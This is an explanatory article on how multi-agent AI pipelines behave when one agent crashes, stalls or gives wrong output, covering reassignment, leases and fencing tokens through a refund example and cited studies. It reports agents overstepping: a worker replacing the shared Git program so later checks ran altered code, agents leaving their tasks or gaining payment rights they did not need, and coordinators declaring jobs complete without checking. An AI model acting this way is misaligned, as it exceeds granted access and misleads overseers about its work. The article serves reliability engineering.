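# How multi-agent AI pipelines should behave when one agent fails mid-task

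## Multi-agent pipelines and the ways one agent can fail

A multi-agent pipeline is software that divides one job among several AI agents. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool (such as a database query, a payment service or a code editor), reads the result and picks the next call until its task is done. Coding products such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code now start extra agents mid-job, and companies build pipelines for office work too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that processes a new hire and has to coordinate with agents that set up computer access and payroll.

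Any one of these agents can stop, hang or make an error partway through its task while the others continue. The system must then detect the failure, determine how much of the work is done, and get the rest finished. The hard part is doing this without paying, writing or sending anything twice, and without giving another agent powers its own job doesn't require.

### How a pipeline works

The coordinator divides the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. It may be an agent itself or an ordinary program. The agents that carry out the parts are the workers. (Other common names are orchestrator, lead or main agent for the coordinator, and sub-agent or teammate for a worker.)

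A hypothetical retailer has 60 approved refunds to process. Its coordinator runs four workers. A checker reads the orders, and a payer, the only worker that can move money, issues refunds of up to €200 each. A bookkeeper records the refunds in the ledger, and a notifier emails the customers.

A coordinator usually starts a worker by sending it a message that describes the task. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes a Codex worker as operating on the same files as the agent that started it, keeping its own conversation, and reporting back when it finishes. Some systems add a task list. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature, describes one in which every task is pending, in progress or completed, and a task can depend on other tasks. A file lock prevents two workers from claiming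 the same task at once. Workers also have mailboxes and can write to each other without going through the coordinator.

The agents also work in a shared state, which includes everything they can change, such as files, databases, the ledger and customers' bank balances. One worker's actions can affect another's task through this state, causing trouble even when no agent has failed. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Claude Code run in which two workers each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, and one of them carried on with the other's test data. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says that roles, messages and shared files make it easier to divide work but bring conflicting writes, unclear ownership and stale reads, where an agent acts on data that has since changed.

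### Three layouts and what each loses

In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, for example from checker to payer to bookkeeper to notifier. When one stops, the agents after it run out of input, but any work they have already finished survives. How much the user loses depends on which agent fails. *PublicAgent* (2025), which describes a system for analysing open data, tested the effect of removing individual agents. The system produced no meaningful output when either the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it was removed. It still produced an answer when the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report was removed, but the answer was less detailed or contained logical inconsistencies.

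When a coordinator gives separate parts of a task to separate workers and one worker stops, the pipeline loses only that worker's part, provided the coordinator continues without it. The coordinator is the weak point because workers generally cannot see the full task, as Reid and colleagues point out. If the coordinator stops, no other agent can put the parts together. Much the same happens if the coordinator waits forever for a stopped worker.

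Peer agents that share a task list lose the least capacity when one fails, because the others keep claiming tasks. But unless something resets the task that the stopped agent had claimed, it stays "in progress", no other agent takes it, and tasks that depend on it cannot start. Anthropic warns of a milder version, in which an agent finishes a task but doesn't mark it completed, which also blocks the dependent tasks. Peers also have to agree on who owns what. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) examined pairs of coding tasks that made contradictory demands on the same code. In a condition where 85% of the agents' conversations assigned an owner to the contested code, conflicts fell from 67% to 18% of runs.

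Two experiments compared how well different agent layouts withstand faults, with different results for hierarchies. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent at a time produce errors, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now well out of date. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in flat groups (where every agent talks to all the others), and 5.5% in hierarchies. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or altered messages between newer models and found the hierarchy as fragile as the chain. Under these faults, the hierarchy completed 3.2% of tasks, the chain 3.3%, and a layout they also call flat 53.0%.

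A second copy of the information is probably what helped in both studies, though the layouts' labels don't show this. In the hierarchies that Huang and colleagues tested, several agents worked on the same sub-task, so the agent at the top received more than one version of the answer. The hierarchy of Zhou and colleagues had one supervisor and one worker, while their flat layout was the chain plus a second, direct route from the worker to the agent that made the final decision. The copy also has to exist by the time of the fault. When Zhou and colleagues dropped the request to the worker instead of the worker's finished evidence, the extra route made almost no difference. In the refund pipeline, only one agent makes payments, and the only second record of what it did is whatever the payment service kept.

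### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | What it would look like in the payer | What the other agents can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Crash: the agent stops | Its process dies, or the model service rejects its next request | An error message if the surrounding software sends one, otherwise silence |
| Stall: the agent runs without progress | It waits on a payment service that never answers, or repeats the same lookup | No result, and perhaps a log full of identical calls |
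| Partial output | It pays 50 refunds and reports the batch as complete | A normal report that covers too little |
| Plausible wrong output | It pays all 60, some of them at the wrong amount | A normal report, with an error that appears only on comparison with the orders |

A crash is the easiest failure to handle when software reports it. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's agent teams, a worker whose turn ends on an error from the model service sends the lead a notice with the error text. A worker whose process has died cannot send that notice, so from the outside it looks like one that has stalled or is just slow.

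Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten types of fault into five agent applications and catalogued the trace that each type left in the logs. An agent stuck in a loop was easy to identify because it called the same tool with the same input at least three times. Delays between agents were much harder to identify. When the researchers added 15 seconds to an agent's reply, the measured change in duration ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer, because the agent's own work varied that much anyway. An agent can also sit idle because it never received its task. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a user whose receiving agent got no task from a handoff because the software had added the user's message to the chat history too late.

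Partial output can be detected if something checks for the missing piece. *StateAct* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, describes a calendar import where a check of the calendar's own store found only 8 of 14 events. The copy in the downloads folder was complete, so checking that folder would not have revealed the problem. Zhou and colleagues traced a run in which a message arrived normally but lacked three required pieces of evidence, and the agent assigned to verify it accepted it.

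An agent can also produce output that is wrong but plausible, so nothing appears to be missing. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a chain whose later stages committed to a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. Reid and colleagues give a realistic hypothetical in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K" and a purchasing agent places rush orders for 105,000. Checking whether an agent is still running does not detect this kind of failure. *MeshHeal* (2026) borrows the term "gray failure" for an agent that stays available while its work deteriorates, and relies on reviews of the agent's output to detect it. Sometimes no single agent is at fault. *Dittany* (2026), which presents a framework for repairing multi-agent systems, observes that several agents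 can complete their assigned parts and still leave some of the user's request undone.

A silent failure occurs when the rest of the pipeline accepts incomplete or wrong output with no error signal. It can do more damage than a crash because the bookkeeper and the notifier then use that output in their own work.

### Why agents are harder to replace than programs

Engineers have been restarting crashed programs for decades, and much of what they learned applies to multi-agent pipelines, but some of it depends on assumptions that don't hold for agents.

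In a multi-agent pipeline, ten minutes of silence from an agent is weak evidence that it has failed, and an agent that never reports may have done a good part of its task. Li and colleagues describe a Kimi Code run with a 40-minute limit, in which the job was to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequence data. At 17.5 minutes the coordinator handed 22 of the tool's commands to 20 workers. Two workers reported back, at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes. The other 18 were still running when time ran out, and the coordinator, which had assumed a two-hour limit, was still waiting for the whole batch. Five of those 18 had written source files to the shared folder without reporting completion. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

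Much of an agent's progress is also held in its context, which no other agent can read. The context is the text the model is working from, including its instructions, the tool results so far and its own notes. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* treats this separation as good design. Its example is an order-lookup agent that reads a full order history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments) that the main agent needs. This keeps the main agent's context short, but if the lookup agent fails before it reports, everything it had worked out is lost. Li and colleagues describe this kind of loss in a Claude Code run that had to port a program to the language Rust. The coordinator kept relaunching a stalled design task with the same instructions. Each replacement started without the earlier findings, so it reread the source code and repeated the same trials. When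 the deadline arrived after four attempts, the output consisted of a package configuration file.

A second attempt may not follow the same steps as the first, either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs and found that repeating an evaluation under identical settings changed the score by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choices, did not reduce the variation. Those scores are averages over many tasks, so the variation on a single task can be wider. This matters for payments because a conventional program that restarts will normally send the same request again, which gives the payment service a chance to recognise the duplicate. A replacement agent might word the payment reference differently, merge two refunds to the same customer, or start from the bottom of the list.

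Finally, the instructions are in ordinary language. Traditional distributed systems mostly exchange structured messages and have explicit ways of catching errors in them, as Zhou and colleagues note, whereas agents often send each other free text that each one interprets for itself. An instruction like "Finish the remaining refunds" becomes unclear when one refund is in doubt. Agents also pursue a goal instead of following a fixed series of steps, so they improvise when something breaks. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) considers a workflow that scans a file and verifies an authorization before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent may find another scanner or may upload the file without scanning it, and the file arrives in both cases.

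### The payer goes silent

Suppose the retailer's payer stops responding partway through the 60 refunds. It has received confirmation for 23, sent the 24th without receiving confirmation, and not started the other 36. The coordinator knows only that the payer has stopped responding, plus whatever the payer reported before then.

The obvious response is reassignment, which means giving the unfinished task to a replacement agent. This risks contention, where two or more agents compete or interfere with each other over the same resource, such as a task, file or record. If the payer was only slow and starts up again, both agents will be working through the same list. Even if the payer has failed, the 24th customer will receive the money twice if the replacement resends a refund that had already gone through. Duplicating all 37 unsettled refunds, at up to €200 each, could cost the retailer up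 to €7,400.

The other danger is scope creep, where an agent does more than its assigned task or uses more access than the task needs. None of the three surviving workers can pay anyone. The notifier is idle and already has the customer list, so the coordinator gives it payment rights. An agent set up to send email can now move money, and it will keep that power after the last refund unless something revokes it. *Kaer* (2026) notes that multi-agent frameworks already replan work or reassign roles after a failure, but without enforcing security constraints.

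A coordinator can avoid both dangers by doing nothing, since no customer is refunded twice and no permissions change. But 36 people, perhaps 37, never receive their money, and the bookkeeper and the notifier keep waiting for payments that will not be made. Li and colleagues found runs like this, in which a worker failed and the coordinator did not retry the task, reassign it or take it over.

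## What current systems do when an agent fails

Li and colleagues counted 42 such cases in a study of three coding products that start workers without being told to: Codex running GPT-5.4, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, and Kimi Code running Kimi K3. They ran each product twice on 354 programming tasks, once with workers allowed and once with a single agent doing everything, for a total of 2,124 runs. A hundred of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and involved fixing one known issue in an existing codebase. The other 254 were much bigger, such as rebuilding a command-line program from its documentation or porting a library to another language.

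Adding workers often lowered scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code solved 83% of the tasks alone and 59% with workers. Kimi Code fell from 77% to 59%, and Codex stayed at 71%. Workers helped most on LoopsBench, the benchmark with the largest jobs, where Claude Code's score rose from 7.1% to 21.4%. That sample had only 28 tasks, so the rise was from two solved tasks to six. The parallel runs also used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, depending on the product, and were usually slower.

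### What went wrong in the parallel runs

Two annotators independently read the full log of each of the 1,062 parallel runs, next to the log of the single-agent run on the same task. They labelled what went wrong using a list of 28 failure patterns and found 804 instances, spread over 650 runs. The labels apply to a run as a whole, so one instance can involve several workers. These are the ones that bear on recovery:

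| What happened | Instances | Share of all 804 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wrote to the same or related files without coordinating | 213 | 26.5% |
| A worker was cut off before it finished | 128 | 15.9% |
| A worker failed and nobody retried, reassigned or took over its task | 42 | 5.2% |
| A retry started without the progress of earlier attempts | 25 | 3.1% |
| The coordinator declared the job complete without fully checking it | 18 | 2.2% |
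| A worker's finished result went unused | 13 | 1.6% |
| The coordinator kept waiting blindly for a timeout | 12 | 1.5% |

The percentages are shares of the problems that the annotators found, so they can't be used to work out how likely a coordinator is to abandon a failed worker's task. That would require the number of workers that failed, which the study doesn't give. Its average number of workers per run implies roughly 10,000 workers in total. The 42 instances of abandoned work would be a very poor record if 50 of those workers failed, but if 2,000 failed, the coordinators may have coped nearly every time. The annotators had no label for successful takeovers, so these weren't counted.

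Li and colleagues separately examined 131 tasks where the parallel run beat the single-agent run. They found that workers helped by doing complementary parts of the job, building alternative versions, or catching the coordinator's mistakes. They did not list rescuing a failed worker's task as a reason for the better results, though it may have happened in some of those runs.

In one of the 42 instances of abandoned work, Claude Code was porting a JSON library and had assigned a worker to search for inputs that would break the new program's argument parsing. A burst of requests triggered the model service's rate limit, which interrupted the worker. The rate limit was temporary, so a restart would probably have worked, but the coordinator neither restarted the worker nor did the search itself before time ran out. The finished program passed 147 of 148 tests, so the damage looks slight.

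This is worrying because the missing work was a check. If a worker that writes code disappears, the code is missing and the tests fail, but losing a worker that looks for errors leaves the product looking just as finished as before. If the refund pipeline's checker failed in the same way and the coordinator carried on, the payer would still issue 60 refunds and the ledger would still balance.

Restarting a worker doesn't guarantee recovery either. The Claude Code run described earlier made four attempts at the same design task, retrying without earlier progress, and produced no program. It would still score highly if recovery were measured by the number of reassignments.

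The 128 early cut-offs are a different sort of failure, because many of the workers were probably working normally when the run ended. In a Claude Code run that had to rebuild a log-highlighting tool, the coordinator sent workers to investigate ten areas of the tool's behaviour, then kept launching more workers to criticise the findings until the deadline. The deadline terminated the unfinished workers before they could return anything and left the coordinator with a partial program that would not build. Replacing the workers would not have helped by then, and the coordinator needed to stop delegating much earlier and collect what it had.

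Waiting for a worker can also be a mistake. In another Claude Code run, the coordinator had already built and checked its program when it started a ten-minute wait for a worker that hadn't finished. The run timed out before the coordinator could give its final response. The program passed all 39 tests, so the coordinator should have ignored the slow worker.

### Whether the coordinator can react at all

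The three products differ in what the coordinator does while its workers are running, and this limits how it can respond to a failure. Kimi Code launches workers in a batch, and its coordinator is paused until the whole batch finishes, so it can't reassign one worker's task in the meantime. That is why the coordinator in the seqtk run never got another turn. Claude Code's coordinator writes a script that schedules the workers in stages and specifies the dependencies between stages. Codex starts a worker and immediately returns control to the coordinator, which can continue its own part of the job while results arrive one by one.

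Codex's arrangement looks best for recovery because the coordinator is still running and can notice when something goes wrong. But it also means one more agent is working in the same files. Uncoordinated writes made up 62.9% of the problems annotators found in Codex's runs, compared with 26.5% overall. In one run, the coordinator had already written and built a Rust program when a worker replaced two of the program's files with a different layout. The coordinator noticed and had to reconcile the two versions, and the result still passed its test.

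Agents that were working normally can therefore collide even when no task has been reassigned. The study doesn't separately report collisions between a replacement and a worker that turned out to be alive, so the 213 instances can't be used to estimate how much contention reassignment adds. They do show that a coordinator can't rely on agents to avoid collisions, and a replacement working on its predecessor's files is probably more likely than most agents to cause one.

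Duplicate work sometimes helped. In a Codex run that had to rebuild a game environment, the coordinator and a worker each wrote their own version. The coordinator combined the better parts and passed 292 of 391 tests, while the single-agent run passed none. If either agent had failed, the other's version would have survived. Duplication does little harm in programming, because an agent can discard a spare draft, but it doesn't suit refunds, where the duplicate is a second payment.

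### A failure taxonomy with no crashes in it

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is an earlier classification that many papers use as their reference. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed the categories from 150 logs, then assembled more than 1,600 annotated logs from seven multi-agent frameworks. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now old.

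Some of MAST's 14 failure modes are relevant here. "Step repetition" covers an agent that keeps redoing finished steps, which is one way to stall. Two others cover missing or incorrect verification, which lets silent failures go uncaught. But none covers an agent that crashes or stops responding.

The MAST category closest to a crash is "premature termination", where a conversation or task ends before the agents have met its goals. An annotator could file a crashed worker there, but that would group it with agents that wrongly decided they had finished, and the two call for different responses. An agent that stopped too early needs someone to check its output and send it back to work, while a crashed one needs a restart or a replacement. *Maat* (2026), which describes software for checking the work that agents hand to each other, runs into this gap when it maps its features onto MAST. It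 pairs its monitoring of whether agents are still alive with "Premature termination / unhealthy execution", but the second half of that name isn't in MAST.

The kind of system that Cemri and colleagues studied may explain part of the gap. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between agents with different owners, points out that the MAST logs came from systems whose agents shared a coordinator and a workspace. It argues that three of the modes, including step repetition, depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. When all the agents run inside one program, a crash may well end the whole run, leaving no surviving agents whose response an annotator could label.

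MAST is still useful for describing bad output and a replacement agent that strays from its task. Two of its failure modes fit such a replacement, one for agents that disobey their assigned role and one for agents that drift from the task. It can't be used to argue that crashes are rare or that coordinators handle them well, because it gave annotators nowhere to record either. Cemri and colleagues don't present its list of failure modes as exhaustive. Anyone quoting its percentages should check which version they come from, since *Maat* notes that the figures for individual modes changed between revisions.

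### What developers complain about

Bug reports are another source of evidence, written by people trying to get real software to work. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* started with 22,848 closed issues from 21 open-source projects, all opened before mid-November 2025. A language model and then a human reader filtered these to 944 that concerned multi-agent problems.

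Very few of the 944 are explicitly about recovery. Seven are recovery failures, where the software didn't restore a correct state after an error, and five are errors it didn't handle. Another seven involve tasks that didn't reach the right agent, and four involve tasks that ran more than once. In the example given for a recovery failure, a safety check in OpenAI's agent toolkit raised an error, but the earlier agent's response stayed in the session history. The example of a repeated task is a CrewAI user's complaint that "Agents work twice in every run".

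These numbers almost certainly understate the problem. The researchers recorded only one issue per report, and developers tend to describe the symptom they can see. If a coordinator ignores a failed worker, the user sees a chain that stops early or an answer with a piece missing. The study's list of fixes supports this reading. Of the 45 fixes that improved error handling, only five resolved reports filed under error handling. Fourteen resolved reports about orchestration, the largest category, which covers handoffs, execution order and runs that end too early or never end.

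Some other reports concern the mechanisms that recovery depends on. One Flowise user found that a sequence of agents randomly failed to retrieve its checkpoints, the saved progress from which work can resume. A user of claude-flow, a third-party tool for running groups of Claude agents, proposed adding retries, health checks and circuit breakers, which stop a program from calling a service that keeps failing. All three are standard in server software, and the request suggests that they were missing or inadequate in claude-flow.

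Closed GitHub issues are a skewed sample because they come from popular frameworks and leave out whatever companies fix privately. One researcher also categorized most of them. The issues show that failed recoveries and duplicated tasks occur in practice, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

### What Anthropic documents for agent teams

Anthropic's page on agent teams, a feature of Claude Code, describes how they are supposed to work. An agent team consists of separate sessions working from the shared task list described earlier, and the feature is off by default. Li and colleagues tested a different Claude Code feature, scripted workflows.

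The session the user starts becomes the coordinator and keeps that role until the session ends. It can assign tasks to workers, or workers can claim the next task when they finish one.

If the payer from the refund example were a worker in such a team and the model service rejected one of its requests, the coordinator would receive a notice with the error text. The refund task would presumably stay "in progress", because none of the three task states means failed, and the other workers would skip it. Anthropic describes no timer that returns an abandoned task to the list, so, as documented, the task moves again only when the coordinator or a person intervenes.

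The user does much of the recovery work. In its troubleshooting guidance, Anthropic warns that workers "may stop after encountering errors instead of recovering", and tells the user to read the worker's output and then either give it more instructions or start a replacement. The coordinator can also reassign work when a worker gets stuck, which is partly why Anthropic recommends five or six tasks per worker. But the page doesn't describe what would prompt the coordinator to reassign work, or what it should check first.

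A replacement agent starts with the project's standing instructions and the coordinator's opening prompt, but it doesn't receive the coordinator's conversation. If the prompt has little detail, the agent is in the same position as the replacements in Li and colleagues' study that kept rereading the same source code.

Agent teams can avoid this. If the coordinator messages a stopped worker that ran inside the coordinator's terminal session, Claude Code restarts the worker and restores any saved conversation, up to the last saved message. For the payer, that could include the 23 confirmed refunds, but it wouldn't show whether the 24th had gone through. If the user closes the session and resumes it later, Claude Code doesn't bring these workers back, and the coordinator may try to message agents that no longer exist until the user tells it to start new ones.

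Stopping a worker that hangs is also awkward. The coordinator sends a shutdown request, which the worker can refuse with an explanation. A worker that agrees still finishes its current request or tool call before it exits. If the payer is waiting on a payment service that never responds, a shutdown request may not stop it. The user can stop a worker directly from the terminal, but that requires someone to be watching.

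The file lock on task claims doesn't stop two workers from changing the same file while they work on different tasks. Anthropic warns that this leads to overwrites and advises giving each worker its own set of files. For tasks that appear stuck, it advises users to check whether the work is actually done before changing the status. That check is sound before any reassignment, but the software doesn't do it automatically.

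### Too little takeover, or too much

When an agent fails, abandoned work is better documented than other agents taking on too much. Li and colleagues report 42 labelled instances of abandoned work, with a worked example, and a vendor itself warns that workers may stop instead of recovering. No comparable count exists of cases in which a replacement, or a coordinator standing in for a failed worker, went beyond the original task.

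The available evidence concerns agents that overstepped while everything else was running normally. Anthropic mentions that the coordinator sometimes starts doing the workers' tasks itself instead of waiting for them, and suggests telling it to wait. This is close to the feared behaviour, since a coordinator that treats a slow worker as a failed one will duplicate work still in progress. In one of the open-source bug reports, an AutoGen user asked why an agent could use another agent's tools. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* includes a failure mode called "scope distortion", which it treats as a sharper form of disobeying the task specification, but this concerns how agents delegate work, not how they recover it.

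The imbalance in the evidence partly reflects where researchers have looked. Li and colleagues studied coding agents, scored by tests on the finished program. A worker that does too much there may waste time or overwrite a file, but it can't pay a customer or read someone's personnel record, and using access it didn't need won't lower its test score. None of the 28 failure patterns concerns permissions, though one incident in the study would have fitted such a category. A worker replaced the copy of Git, the version-control program, that all the agents in its run shared, and later checks that called Git ran the altered program without any warning.

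## Withdrawing the failed agent's claim and preventing collisions

A coordinator may declare a worker dead while it is still running, and the worker will have no record of that decision. Suppose the payer has spent eight minutes waiting for the model service to answer. It still has its list of refunds, its instructions and its password for the payment service. When the answer comes, the payer sends refund 25 because that is next on the list. If a replacement started work five minutes ago, it has probably paid customer 25 already.

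The coordinator therefore has to withdraw the payer's claim before it gives the task to another agent. This requires both taking the payer's name off the task list and ensuring that anything the payer sends afterward has no effect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes between who should be doing the work and whose changes the system should accept. The task list in Claude Code's agent teams controls only who should be doing the work.

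Long pauses happen even in conventional software. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) mentions programs that freeze for several minutes while they clean up memory, and an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds. A bug in the HBase database once let a frozen program resume writing after its claim had expired. Agents pause far more often. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on conflicts between agents, points out that a model can take seconds or minutes to choose an action that a tool then carries out in milliseconds. An agent spends most of its time between looking at something and acting on it, and other agents can make changes in the meantime.

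### Locks and leases

The simplest form of claim is a lock, a record that one agent holds a resource and that others must wait until it releases it. A crashed agent never releases its lock, so a plain lock would block the resource permanently. Locks are also often voluntary. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes Google's lock service, where holding the lock on a file prevents other programs from taking the same lock but not from changing the file. The lock therefore protects the file only if every program tries to take it before making changes.

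A lease fixes the blockage by expiring unless its holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. A workstation with a 10-second lease on a file could use its copy for that time without checking with the server, and the server would not change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashed, the server waited for the lease to expire before making a change, which delayed other users by a few seconds. For files that only one workstation used, the 10-second lease cut the checking traffic to a tenth of what constant checking required.

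A short lease frees a dead holder's resource quickly, but it needs frequent renewal and is more likely to expire while the holder is merely slow. Early expiry is a bigger problem for agents than for workstations. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a design for agents that share documents, in which the system frees a document and restores its last saved version when the agent editing it takes too long. The paper reports that a timer that was too short discarded good edits because the model was still generating them.

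Gray and Cheriton warn that the server can consider a lease expired while the holder still relies on it if the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow.

Even with perfect clocks, an expired lease doesn't stop its former holder from acting. Kleppmann explains why having the payer check its lease just before each refund doesn't solve this. The payer may check at 10:00:00, find that its lease runs until 10:00:05, and freeze for a minute before it sends the request. Or it may send the request at once and the network may deliver it a minute late. In both cases, the refund arrives after the lease has expired, even though the payer checked it as instructed.

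### Fencing tokens and the refund case

The solution is to have the receiving service check the claim. Each time an agent takes over a task, it gets a fencing token, a number higher than any issued before, and sends it with every request. The service records the highest token it has seen and rejects requests with a lower one. In Kleppmann's example, a program with token 33 freezes, and a second program takes over with token 34 and writes to storage. When the first program resumes and sends its write, the storage service rejects it.

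Google was already doing this in 2006. Burrows describes "sequencers", which carry a lock's name and a number that rises each time the lock changes from free to held. Adding this protection to an existing file server required one extra parameter in each write request and one condition in the server's code. Commercial products such as Hazelcast offer locks that issue these tokens.

Say the retailer's payer holds token 7 and its replacement holds token 8:

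| Event | Payment service checks tokens | Payment service ignores tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The payer pays refunds 1 to 23, sends the 24th and goes silent | Accepts them | Accepts them |
| The coordinator withdraws the claim and registers token 8 | Will now refuse token 7 | No change |
| The replacement pays refunds 25 to 40 | Accepts them | Accepts them |
| The payer wakes up and sends refund 25 | Refuses it | Pays customer 25 a second time |
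| Both agents work through to refund 60 | Refuses everything from the payer | Pays customers 25 to 60 twice, at a cost of up to €7,200 |

The second row of the table is easy to get wrong. In Kleppmann's version, the service registers a new token only when it receives a request carrying it, so token 7 still works until the replacement makes its first payment. The replacement may well spend three minutes reading the payment history before it pays anyone, and the old payer could resume and pay customer 25 just after the replacement has checked. The replacement would then pay customer 25 again, with a valid token. Burrows also allows the receiving server to check a token against the lock service's own record, which closes this gap. In the refund pipeline, the coordinator should make token 8 current before letting anyone investigate what the old payer had done.

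Fencing also can't show whether the 24th refund went through. If it did and the replacement sends it again with token 8, the service will accept the token as current and pay a second time. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) adopts an explicit rule that a new token shuts out the old holder but never counts as evidence that the old holder's action didn't happen.

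In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in single-use permission tokens. An agent that retries or resumes after a crash can get a fresh token and repeat an action that the user authorized only once, even though each token is used correctly. They prevented this by keeping a lasting record of what the user had authorized and using a receiving service that recognizes repeats.

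### When the payment service doesn't check

A commercial payment service has no particular reason to support a retailer's private numbering scheme. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed the Redlock locking scheme, made this objection on his blog, antirez (2016), the day after Kleppmann criticised Redlock. He argued that people most need strong locks when they have no other control over the resource, such as an outside company's programming interface or a machine that moves physical objects. If the resource can already reject outdated requests, a weak lock that usually works may be enough.

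Sanfilippo has a point, and refunds are a good example. But the lack of a check at the payment service doesn't make an expired lease any safer. His own suggestion was to give each lock a random token, write it to the resource, and allow a change only if the same token is still there. This also requires the receiving system to compare tokens.

If the payment service doesn't do the comparison, the retailer can put a gateway in front of it. Jarmak allows the check to happen either at the target or at a gateway that every change has to pass through. The gateway would be a small conventional program, and the only one with the password for the payment service. The payer and its replacement would send their requests to the gateway, which would forward only those with the current token. Since the coordinator sends the current token directly to the gateway, a random token would work as well as a rising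 number.

Jarmak argues that checking the token in the coordinator when it hands out the task is not enough, because the coordinator's information about which workers are alive may be wrong.

An agent can bypass the gateway and pay customers without presenting a token if it still has its own password for the payment service, or access to a general-purpose command line where that password is stored. *LeaseGuard* (2026) describes a broker program that intercepts an agent's actions before they run and is designed to close such routes. The broker identifies the file, process or other resource an action would actually affect before it looks for leases, so an agent can't avoid a lease by using a different name for the same file. It also blocks any operation it doesn't recognise.

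A gateway still can't recall a request it forwarded just before the coordinator withdrew the claim. But it can keep a list of these requests, so that only one or two refunds are uncertain.

Google had a cruder fallback for servers that couldn't check sequencers. When a lock's holder failed or became unreachable, Chubby kept everyone else from taking the lock for a set period of up to a minute, to give late requests time to arrive. Burrows calls this imperfect, and it is weaker still for agents, because a model can easily run for longer than a minute and then send a new request. Killing the payer's process and cancelling its password are better precautions, though neither undoes a request the payment service has already accepted.

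The system also needs a record of the current token that survives worker crashes. Jarmak thinks an ordinary database is enough for a modest number of agents. The database must prevent two rival coordinators from issuing the same token.

### Cursor's agents and their locks

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried locks in 2026 with agents that were supposed to organise themselves. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents of equal status that shared one file listing who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file, claim a task, update the file and release the lock.

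Some agents held the lock for too long or didn't release it, and some failed while holding it. Others tried to take a lock they already held, or changed the file without locking it. Even when the locking worked, the agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later account by Lin, reports that more detailed instructions didn't help.

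Cursor then switched to optimistic concurrency control, in which agents can read the file at any time, but a write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. A dead agent can't block the others because it holds no lock. Lin found this simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the work kept changing without much progress.

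Cursor settled on a design that mostly avoids the need for agents to coordinate. Planner agents divide up the project and create tasks. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code, and sends the planner a written handover when it finishes. Workers don't communicate with one another. Cursor also tried an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. The system peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour during a week-long run that built a web browser.

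Cursor accepts some errors in exchange for this speed. Agents sometimes change the same file, and the company lets the resulting conflicts get resolved over time. When it had required every change to be completely correct, one small mistake could stop the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix unrelated problems, and many got in each other's way trying to fix the same one. This was clearly scope creep triggered by a failure, although the failure was in the code and not in an agent.

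These are Cursor's accounts of its own engineering. The company also changed the models, instructions and division of roles along the way, so the improvement can't be credited to removing the locks. The lock errors are still informative because an agent had to remember every step. Yang and colleagues argue that asking agents to manage locks demands much more of a model than having the surrounding software manage them, as in Claude Code's agent teams.

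Separate copies seem to help in other systems too. Yang and colleagues cite results from CAID, a coding system that gives each agent its own working copy and checks the changes when it merges them. It scored 63.3% with separate copies, 55.5% when agents shared one copy, and 57.2% with a single agent. Agents sharing a copy did slightly worse than one agent alone, which fits how often Li and colleagues saw uncoordinated writes.

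### Marcus and leases that follow an agent's pace

Marcus is software that runs many coding agents in parallel, each on its own Git branch, a separate line of changes. Its *Resilience and Task Recovery System* describes leases that Marcus manages entirely by itself. Marcus extends an agent's lease whenever the agent calls one of Marcus's tools, so agents don't send separate signals to show that they are alive.

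The time allowed depends on the agent's progress. An agent that has never reported progress can lose its task after 80 seconds of silence, while one that is between 25% and 75% finished gets 150 seconds. Before taking a task away, Marcus also checks the silence against a limit based on that agent's reporting history, by default 1.5 times its median interval between progress reports. An agent that usually reports every three minutes therefore gets four and a half minutes.

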